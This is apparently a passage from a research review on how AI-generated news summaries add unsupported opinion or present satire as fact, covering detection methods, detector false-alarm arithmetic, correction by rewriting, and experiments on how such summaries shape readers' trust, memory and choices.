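Subbiah, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Is the Top Still Spinning?*, studied this problem in summaries of short stories. One summary described an alien abduction, although the story mentioned only a "strange figure", and readers disagreed about whether this was a fair inference. All three annotators agreed on 73% of the claims in summaries written by language models and 76% of those in summaries written by graduate students, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers had a model write deliberately ambiguous claims, agreement was 27%, compared with 56%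 for claims meant to be clear. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the wording of the claims, not from careless annotators.

Subbiah and colleagues use "ambiguous" as a separate label and a fourth label, "N/A", for commentary, such as a closing remark that a story is about the power of love. Exempting commentary is reasonable for fiction, but an assistant may end a news summary with its own verdict, as ChatGPT did when it called the figures behind the tariffs "exaggerated". A checker shouldn't exempt closing remarks in news summaries.

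Some sentences leave it unclear whose opinion they express. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John stresses how much executives have helped him over the years, "highlighting the importance of mentorship". The point about mentorship could be John's or the writer's. If the context doesn't show which, Claimify discards the whole sentence. A checker for added opinion should flag it instead, because readers of the summary can't tell either.

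A checker can also miss that a summary has left out the speaker. Suppose an article reports that the opposition called a delay a disgrace, and the summary says "The delay is a disgrace". The key word appears in both, but a careful entailment check should still reject the sentence, since the article doesn't endorse the opposition's view. Instructions that tolerate omissions can lead a checker to accept it. For example, the benchmark paper *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instructs a judge to treat a sentence as consistent even if it omits specific details, "one, some or all". The rule exists because every summary leaves things out, but a judge could mistake the opposition's name for one of those details.

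### Arguing for and against a summary

The benchmark by Min and colleagues explicitly counts added opinion as an error. One of its four error types, the "out-of-article error", is a sentence that introduces "facts, subjective opinions, or biases" that can't be confirmed from the source. The other three are wrong names or numbers, wrong relationships between things, and sentences that contradict the source entirely.

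The researchers collected 150 documents, including news articles, medical papers, government reports and transcripts of meetings, and translated them into Chinese. Eight models produced 2,250 summaries in the two languages. Three copies of a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, then took different roles for each summary sentence:

1. The Advocate looks for evidence in the source that the sentence is faithful.
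2. The Skeptic looks for evidence that it isn't, and names the type of error.
3. The Adjudicator compares both arguments with the source and gives a provisional verdict.

Three paid online workers read the arguments and the verdict, then decided for themselves. To test the workers' labels, two specialists relabelled 624 sentences from this benchmark and 624 from an earlier one, UniSumEval, whose workers had seen only one model's view. The balanced accuracy of the workers' labels was 92.8% in the new benchmark and 80.1% in the old one. About 95% of the wrong labels in UniSumEval matched the model's suggestion, so the workers had apparently deferred to it. The two benchmarks use different documents, so the debate may not explain the whole improvement. Atasoy and colleagues' reviewers had read the models' explanations, so they may also have deferred to the models.

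Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the most faithful summaries, with 89.4% of its sentences faithful in English and 82.7% in Chinese. The figures for GPT-4o were 86.1% and 78.4%. The workers read the Chinese summaries in English translation, so some of the errors may come from the translation. Both models are now old. The results also don't show how many of the errors were opinions, because the out-of-article category includes invented facts too.

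Min and colleagues also tested four models as judges working alone instead of debating. The table shows how strongly their faithfulness scores correlated with the human scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.41 |

Claude rated its own summaries more generously than other judges did, and Llama rated its own more harshly, so it is safer to use a judge model that did not write the summaries.

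This study doesn't clearly show that LLM judges are better than older methods. On English news, the entailment checker AlignScore reached a correlation of 0.73, while FineSurE, which uses GPT-4o, reached 0.42. On meetings, FineSurE did better, with 0.70 against AlignScore's 0.56. But elsewhere the paper reports a FineSurE score of 0.74 on English news, so at least one of its figures must be wrong or come from a different test.

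### Comparing the slant of the source and the summary

Another method compares the slant of the summary with that of the source, instead of looking for unsupported claims. A classifier or language model labels the source, for example as hostile, neutral or favourable to a minister. It then labels the summary on the same scale without seeing the source, and a program compares the two labels. If the article is neutral and the summary hostile, the summary has changed the slant.

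This method can detect slant that no single claim reveals. A summary that reports only the opposition's attack and leaves out the minister's explanation could be fully supported by the article and still get a different label from it. Researchers can also choose a scale that fits the fault they are looking for. For the browser summaries, Xia and colleagues used a classifier that labels a text negative if it contains sarcasm, derision, insults or strongly critical wording, among other things. Of the articles labeled non-negative, 8.8% had a summary labeled negative. Another classifier measured whether a text puts the writer's opinions or personal stories ahead of facts, and only 1.7% of articles had a summary with a more personal tone than the article.

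However, a coarse scale misses a lot of added opinion. If the opposition's attack is enough to make the rail article "negative", a summary that adds a sneer will also be "negative", and the labels will match. One sneer in a long summary may also be too little to change the label. When the labels do differ, the method doesn't identify the sentence responsible, although a program could delete one sentence at a time and check when the label changes back.

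Labelling both the source and the summary also gives two chances of error. If each label is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, both will be right for only 64% of pairs. Finer scales lead to more errors because neighbouring labels are easier to confuse. Name-swapping, which researchers use to compare summaries of politicians, avoids labelling the source, but it reveals bias across many articles rather than a fault in a particular summary.

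Label comparison and claim checking are best used together, because label comparison can detect an overall change and claim checking can find the sentence that caused it. Neither method is enough to show whether a change in slant is unfaithful, since a fully accurate description of an angry editorial may get a more neutral label than the editorial itself.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

Making a checker stricter to catch more opinions and jokes can also make it reject more good summaries. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes LLM judges that use a checklist of questions to assess summaries of conversations. One revision extended the checklist to cover opinions stated as fact, and added a question about whether the summary treats jokes, sarcasm and reported speech as such. After the revision, the share of good summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%. The revision also added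 checks for misleading omissions and outdated information, so the question about jokes may account for little of the drop.

False alarms matter most when the fault is rare. Suppose that 2.6% of summaries add opinion, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 summaries:

- 26 add opinion, and the detector flags about 23 of them.
- 974 don't, and the detector flags about 97 of them.

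The detector therefore flags about 121 summaries, and only 23 of those flags, or 19%, are right. The detector is accurate by ordinary standards and catches nearly all the bad summaries, but there are so many good summaries that the small share it flags by mistake outnumbers the bad ones it catches.

The 2.6% is the browser audit's figure for neutral articles that got a slanted summary, and it seems to be too low by half. The next table uses the same detector with other rates. The last two rates are the broadcasters' figures for serious added opinion and for any added opinion.

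| Share that add opinion | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% | 23 | 97 | 19% |
| 5.3% | 48 | 95 | 33% |
| 6% | 54 | 94 | 36% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

The 90% and 10% figures are also optimistic. If 2.6% of summaries were faulty, GauntletScore's average rates on the public test would make only about 10% of its flags correct. Its rates for longer news summaries include fewer false alarms, so 24% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss two in five faulty summaries. These rates are for factual errors, and nobody has shown that the same checkers do as well on opinions.

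Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged summaries. If a company deletes them automatically, about four in five deletions will be mistakes. The detector is still very useful if an editor reads them, because the editor can find 23 of the 26 opinionated summaries by reading 121 instead of 1,000.

A second detector can help if the editor reads only the summaries that both detectors flag. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, 68% of these shared flags will be right, and the pair will still catch 21 of the 26. GauntletScore does something similar, counting a contradiction only when two of its models agree. In practice the gain will be smaller, because language models tend to make mistakes on the same sentences.

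The same arithmetic affects estimates of how common added opinion is. A study that counted this detector's flags without correction would report a rate of 12.1%, nearly five times the true one. Researchers who know the detector's error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate and dividing by the difference between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate: (12.1 − 10) ÷ (90 − 10) gives about 2.6%. But the result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. If they thought that rate was 12% instead of 10%, they would conclude that almost no summaries added opinion. Researchers therefore need to test a detector on many good summaries before using it to measure a rare fault.

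### Why a perfect match can hide a parody

None of these methods can detect that a source is satire just by comparing it with a summary. If a summary presented the story of the minister congratulating the tunnel as news, an entailment checker would pass it. Given the question "What did the minister congratulate?", a question-answering checker would get "the tunnel" from both texts. The two texts would also match in tone.

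The checker may even rate the misleading summary higher. A better summary would explain that the article is satirical and mocks the minister, but the article probably states neither, so a strict checker could label that summary unverifiable.

The problem can also arise from the checker's instructions. Xia and colleagues told their model to remove any reference to the article's author, outlet, type or format before judging a sentence. This made sense for their collection of ordinary news, where such details aren't part of the story. With satire, though, the model would have reduced "In a satirical article, the minister congratulated the tunnel" to "The minister congratulated the tunnel" and accepted the sentence with or without the warning.

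To catch the fault, a checker needs information about the source that the text may not contain:

- the name of the publisher, and whether it publishes satire or fiction
- the section or programme, because a broadcaster such as Radio France produces both comedy and news
- the original publisher, if another website has copied the article
- any notice on the website that its contents are invented

Evaluators also need to check separately whether a summary of satire or fiction makes clear what kind of source it is. When a source isn't labelled as satire, a language model could try to recognise the satire from the text, but researchers have mostly tested whether models can explain satire that has already been identified for them.

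Searching for outside evidence is a partial substitute. GauntletScore can search the web and public records in normal use, and a search might show that no reputable newspaper had reported the minister's speech to the tunnel. But this tests accuracy rather than faithfulness, so it would flag a faithful summary of an inaccurate article. It would also miss believable satire, such as the joke about bringing a Tesla to a left-wing family dinner.

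Jokes that the summariser adds are easier to find because the source doesn't contain them. A checker should label the joke about the line opening after the end of the universe as "contradicted", and the one about the minister thanking passengers for their money as "unverifiable". These labels would lead an editor to the sentences, though they don't identify them as jokes.

### Preventing and correcting the fault

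The simplest precaution, telling the model not to add anything, isn't enough. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three models summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, with instructions that prohibited any information not in the trial record. One person scored a sample of 51 summaries on six kinds of fault, with 3 for a fully faithful summary and 1 for a clear violation. Unsupported claims got the worst average, 1.55. Williams didn't compare these results with those from a prompt without the rule, so the rule may have helped somewhat.

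Williams also gave the models abstracts of related research as background. This raised the average entailment score by 0.0125 on a scale from 0 to 1, an improvement that is statistically clear but too small for a reader to notice.

Maheshwari, Taploo and Khudabukhsh (2026), in *NewsLensAI*, had more success with the narrower problem of invented names. They put the main names and terms from each news article in the prompt to guide the summary, which reduced the number of invented names by about 60% across 1,500 articles. There is no obvious reason this should stop a model from writing "feeble excuses", which contains no names. The summaries did use less emotional language than the articles and moderated extreme political views, but neither change is necessarily faithful.

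Correcting a summary after writing it seems more promising for opinion. Subbiah and colleagues gave a language model a story and one claim from its summary. The model had to rewrite the claim if it was ambiguous or unfaithful, and otherwise repeat it unchanged. Any change therefore signals a possible fault as well as correcting it, and the number of changed words roughly indicates how serious the fault was. In the story with the "strange figure", the rewritten claim no longer mentioned aliens. Agreement among annotators about whether claims were faithful rose by 21 percentage points after rewriting.

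The same method could change "The minister made feeble excuses" to "The minister blamed tunnelling problems", and "The delay is a disgrace" to "The opposition called the delay a disgrace". False alarms would also do less harm, because rewriting a good sentence unnecessarily usually produces another good sentence, whereas deleting it loses information.

However, Subbiah and colleagues tested only 96 summaries of amateur stories, and agreement isn't quite the same as faithfulness. Annotators may easily agree about a faithful but bland sentence. If the source is an angry editorial, removing every strong word makes the summary less faithful, so the model's instructions should require it to keep the author's judgements and name the author.

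## How readers judge summaries and what they take from them

Someone who distrusts AI summaries might read in one that the transport minister "made feeble excuses", fail to notice that the article contains no such judgement, and still think less of the minister afterwards. Researchers use different methods to study whether people trust summaries, notice their faults and are influenced by them. Surveys ask people how much they trust AI summaries. Rating studies give people a summary together with its source and ask what is wrong with it. Experiments give different summaries to different groups, then compare what the groups remember or choose. Few of these studies used an added opinion or a parody, so much of the evidence about those faults is indirect.

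### Trust

Many people in Britain trust AI summaries more than they should. In the foreword to their 2025 report on AI assistants, the EBU and BBC cite a separate BBC and Ipsos survey in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. Yet journalists had found a significant fault in 45% of the assistants' answers about the news. The survey asked about summaries of any kind of information, and assistants may well do better with recipes than with news, but complete trust is still hard to justify.

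In the same research, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors. They were predicting their reaction to a hypothetical case, and the figure applies only to errors that readers recognise. An added opinion can harm a broadcaster even if nobody notices that the AI added it. Readers who take "simplistic, even flawed" for RTBF's own verdict on Trump's tariffs will think RTBF is hostile to Trump, without suspecting a mistake in the summary.

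Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences* found that the public also holds media brands directly responsible for what AI does, although 63% look to the government and independent regulators to control it. The findings come from an online survey of 2,000 people in the UK about the use of AI in the media generally. It is reasonable to blame a newspaper for a tool it chose to put on its own website, but much less so to blame SVT for a sentence that Gemini wrote about Viktor Orbán. The survey also found that 43% would be more likely to trust AI in news if someone fact-checked the output.

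A 2026 survey suggests that citing a well-known name makes an AI answer more believable. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite*, describes the Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the AOP, a trade association of online publishers. When people completely trusted the source that an answer cited, more than 90% trusted the answer. That fell to about 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted the source, and about 10% when they completely distrusted it.

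Publishers have an interest in showing that their names are valuable, and the survey doesn't prove that a source's name made people trust the answer. Some people are more trusting than others and would tend to trust both the source and the answer. A better test would show everyone the same answer and randomly vary the named source. If the effect is real, it makes false attribution more serious. Gemini often named a broadcaster without linking to anything the broadcaster had published, and the broadcaster's own audience would be the most likely to believe an opinion attributed to it.

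### Noticing a fault

Readers can't compare a summary with a source they haven't opened, and only a minority say they would open it. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports an AOP survey in which only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a media source in an answer. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for Google's AI Mode, which works more like a chatbot. What people actually do may differ from what they say they would do. They may also click a link to read more about the subject rather than to check the summary.

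People sometimes notice an error because they already know the facts. *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?* (2026) studied AI summaries that used data from sensors in older people's homes to tell relatives how they were doing. One woman's weekly summary reported a nap on Monday, when she had been at the doctor's. The sensors had probably detected movement, and the model had apparently added the nap based on her usual routine. She wrote to her son that perhaps the summary should just say "mom woke up the a.m. Alive!" She had enjoyed catching earlier errors, but by this point they annoyed her. Her son lived elsewhere and, without her message, would have had little reason to doubt the nap. Most people who read news summaries also lack the first-hand knowledge that would help them notice an error.

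Even people who have the source in front of them disagree about what is wrong with a summary. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2021) had five online workers and three experts score the same news summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including consistency with the source. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the online workers' agreement was 0.49 and the experts' was only 0.41. The experts then reviewed the summaries they had disagreed on most, and their agreement rose to 0.71.

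The online workers' higher agreement in the first round doesn't show that they were better judges, because people who all overlook the same sneer also agree. The experts' second round overstates how well they agree, because they knew where they had disagreed. But it does suggest that many of their differences came from haste or from different readings of the instructions, which a second look could fix, though ordinary readers don't take one.

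*Averaging Bias* gives more direct evidence that people overlook faults, since many of the summaries its raters called faithful contained an unfaithful sentence. An added opinion is often a single sentence or word, so it may be just as easy to forgive or miss.

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model to write criticisms of summaries. People who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The criticisms also helped readers find flaws planted in summaries that people had written to be deliberately misleading. The model is now very old, and the finding matters mainly because it showed that a program could direct a person's attention to a fault while leaving the judgment to that person.

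*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) later confirmed the benefit with a model trained to criticise computer code. The model caught more errors than paid human reviewers, but it also flagged errors that weren't there. People working with the model flagged fewer of these false errors than the model did alone. With summaries, the danger is that people defer to the model, as online workers who saw only one model's assessment apparently did in the comparison by Min and colleagues.

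These raters had instructions, payment and the source text, so ordinary readers probably notice less. It is harder to guess whether readers notice an added opinion more easily than a wrong date. A sneer stands out by its tone, so they may suspect it without opening the source, but those who already dislike the minister may find nothing odd about "feeble". Researchers could test this by adding the word to half of a set of summaries, giving people the article, and asking them to mark anything the article doesn't support.

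### Remembering a summary's mistakes

The clearest recent experiment on how summaries affect readers, in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026), tested whether people who had seen an event would later remember a summary's mistake as part of it. The mistake was factual, the wrong road sign, so the experiment applies to added opinion only by analogy.

To see what mistakes AI makes without being told to, Sim and colleagues first asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for factual, neutral summaries of two 25-second animated videos in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. All 20 summaries contained mistakes, and 19 left out the collision, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026). One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road. Two short videos can't establish a general error rate, and summarising a video differs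 from summarising a text.

The second part worked as follows:

1. American adults watched one of the two videos. In one the car approached a stop sign, and in the other a yield sign ("give way" in Britain).
2. One or two days later, they read a summary of the video. Half of them read that an AI had written it, and the others that a professional transcriber had.
3. For some, the summary named the sign they had seen. For the others, the researchers had changed it to the other sign.
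4. Everyone took a memory test of 12 questions about the video, each with two possible answers. One question was about the sign.

*Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* (Khusainov, 2026), an article on the Russian site Medical Insider, gives detailed results from an analysis of 328 people.

| Summary | Correct about the sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading, all readers | 44.8% |
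| Misleading, labelled as written by AI | 46.3% |
| Misleading, labelled as written by a person | 43.4% |

The misleading summary lowered the share of correct answers by almost 39 percentage points, far more than chance could explain. The participants generally remembered the video, since they answered an average of 91.4% of the other 11 questions correctly.

It is less clear that the summary replaced anyone's memory. With two possible answers, a person who remembers nothing will be right half the time, and 44.8% isn't much worse than that. Some participants may never have noticed the sign. McCloskey and Zaragoza (1985) made this objection to earlier experiments of the same kind in *Misleading postevent information and memory for events*. A simple calculation shows how it could apply here. Suppose that the participants fell into three groups:

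| Group | Share of participants | With an accurate summary | With a misleading summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember the sign | 28.4% | All right | All right |
| Don't remember it and follow the summary | 38.8% | All right | All wrong |
| Don't remember it and guess | 32.8% | Half right | Half right |

The accurate summary would then produce 28.4 + 38.8 + 16.4 = 83.6% correct answers, and the misleading one 28.4 + 16.4 = 44.8%. These are the observed figures, although in this version the summary has only filled a gap and hasn't changed anyone's memory. A third group whose summary didn't mention the sign would have shown how many people remembered it unaided, but the experiment compared only accurate and misleading summaries.

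The effect may come partly from filled gaps and partly from altered memories. The difference matters to a court, because a witness whose original memory has survived might still recover it, but it matters less to most readers of summaries, who end up with a false belief either way.

The label made no significant difference. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) concludes that knowing about the AI offered "zero cognitive defense", which is too strong. If the groups were about equal in size, each of the two labels appeared with roughly 80 misleading summaries. With groups that small, the results are compatible with anything from a 12-percentage-point drop in the share of correct answers to an 18-point rise. Still, they show no sign that a general notice about AI protects readers. Khusainov adds that neither trust in AI nor frequent use of chatbots made a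 detectable difference.

Another experiment found a much weaker effect. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, people who read a misleading summary reported slightly more false memories than people who read an honest one or none, but the difference could have been due to chance. People who discussed the material with a misleading chatbot reported the most. One possible reason for the contrast with Sim and colleagues is that these participants could answer "Unsure" when they didn't remember, instead of having to choose between two answers.

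*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary summarising, because its participants read about the event instead of watching it. The 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report about it. Errors in such a report could distort both people's memory and their perception of the incident. The effect on perception is relevant to added opinion because it shows that a false detail can also change a reader's view of what happened. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), the same researchers report that two safeguards, including having people actively review the report, gave partial protection.

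False AI statements can also affect decisions. In the two studies in *When Hallucinations Travel*, with 295 and 242 participants, people chose a medicine after reading standard information about it and an AI's reply. In the first study, more serious fabrications in the reply changed how participants understood a risk, even though they had also read the standard information.

All of these experiments used factual errors, and most gave people some knowledge of the event before they read the error. Most readers of news summaries have no memory of the article to compare with the summary. They would presumably accept a false detail at least as easily, though these experiments didn't test that.

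In a 1974 experiment, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. According to SmarterArticles, people gave higher speeds when the question used "smashed" than when it used "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, though the film had shown none. "Smashed" isn't exactly an opinion, but like "feeble excuses" it describes a real event in a way that implies more than the witness saw. The experiment suggests that a single word can change a reader's picture of the facts, and that a summary with no false statements could still leave readers with false beliefs. However, the word appeared in a question, and the participants had no reason to treat it as a report of what someone else had written.

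### Changing the tone, changing the choice

A summary can also make its source sound kinder or harsher. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. In a separate experiment, they tested whether it affects readers. This is the closest available evidence on added opinion, because the summaries changed an evaluation rather than a fact.

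Four language models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The table gives the percentage of summaries whose label differed from the source's.

| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.0 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9 | 22.1 |
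| Llama 3 8B | 14.5 | 21.9 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 34.5 | 26.2 |

The average of the eight figures is about 22%. Few of the changes were complete reversals. With the interviews, the most common change was from negative to neutral, followed by neutral to negative. With the reviews, most models tended to make praise more lukewarm. Some of the apparent changes must be labelling errors, since GPT-4o mini could mislabel either text in a pair. All four models are now old, and were small or cheap even when they were new.

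The team's experiment supports the paper's assumption that a change in tone affects readers. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that 70 people read either original product reviews or chatbots' summaries of them. Those who read the originals said they would buy the product in 52% of cases, and those who read the summaries in 84%. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy* describes people choosing between two makers of the same household product, such as a kettle or a video doorbell. One maker's review had a summary that was more positive than the original, while the other's had a summary that kept the original tone. People preferred the products with the more positive summaries and would pay 4.5% more for them.

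The headline in Live Science is broader than the result. The researchers had chosen reviews with very positive or very negative conclusions, and the positive summaries made people want to buy. In the measurement, each model turned a neutral or negative review into a positive summary in only about 4% of cases. The experiment shows that a change of tone can have a large effect, but it doesn't show that reading AI summaries makes shoppers 32 percentage points more likely to buy. The purchases were also imaginary, which made them easier to agree to than real ones.

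In a larger experiment, Spiro and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on four publicly debated topics. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed benefits, some had one that stressed harms, and some had no summary. People who had seen a summary reported attitudes closer to the side it stressed. Such a summary needn't contain anything false or openly state an opinion. The result is direct evidence about framing, and it suggests that a summariser who reports only one side of a debate can influence readers as surely as one who adds opinionated wording.

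Summaries can also hide disagreement. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of social media discussions led people to think that polarised threads were balanced. Unlike the other experiments, it measured what readers believed about the source; the shopping experiment, for example, measured what they thought of a kettle. It is therefore directly relevant to summaries that tone down an opinion, such as Edge's report that an article defending Trump "discusses whether" he was responsible. The experiment also found that people conformed more to the majority view when they could see the percentage of commenters who agreed with it.

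The evidence on added opinion still doesn't show whether readers credit an unmarked judgement to the source, which the argument against such judgements depends on. Readers' willingness to buy a kettle doesn't show whose praise they thought they were reading. An experiment could test this by giving each person one of three summaries of the article about the late rail line. The first would report the minister's explanation neutrally, the second would call it "feeble excuses", and the third would report it neutrally and then add, "The summariser finds this explanation feeble." Readers would then say what they thought of the minister and what they thought the newspaper had said. If, compared with the first summary, the second changed both answers and the third changed only the answer about the minister, marking an opinion would protect the newspaper's reputation but not the minister's.

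### Believing satire

There is even less evidence about parody. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on AI errors, describes how in February 2025 Google's AI Overview presented an April Fool's story about "microscopic bees powering computers" as fact. The commentary says that this fooled users as well. But a false answer isn't evidence that anybody believed it, and people may share such answers because they are absurd.

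Surveys show that some people believe satirical stories. *Too many people think satirical news is real* (Garrett, Bond and Poulsen, 2019) describes a study in which more than 800 Americans judged claims from false political stories that were widely shared online, some satirical and others meant to deceive. For eight of the 23 false claims from the *Babylon Bee*, a conservative satirical site, at least 15% of Republicans were confident that the claim was true. Democrats were more often fooled by *The Onion*, though to a lesser extent. Nearly one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to President Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

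The people in this study judged claims without seeing the article or the name of the site. This is much like reading a summary of satire that isn't labelled as satire, so the result is relevant to summaries. However, it doesn't show that these people had read the stories. Some may have first seen the claim in the survey and judged it by what they already thought of the politician, which would also explain why each party tended to believe jokes at the other's expense. A summary that reports such a joke as fact is therefore most likely to mislead people who already dislike its target, and they are also the least likely to check it.

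A label seems to help if it identifies the joke. In *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (Garrett and Poulsen, 2019), an experiment with false Facebook posts, a notice that the publisher described itself as humorous worked better than a warning from fact-checkers or other users. The posts weren't summaries, but a summariser can give readers the same information by starting a sentence with "In a satirical article". The notice was also much more specific than the label in the experiment on road signs, which identified who had written the summary but not what might be wrong with it.
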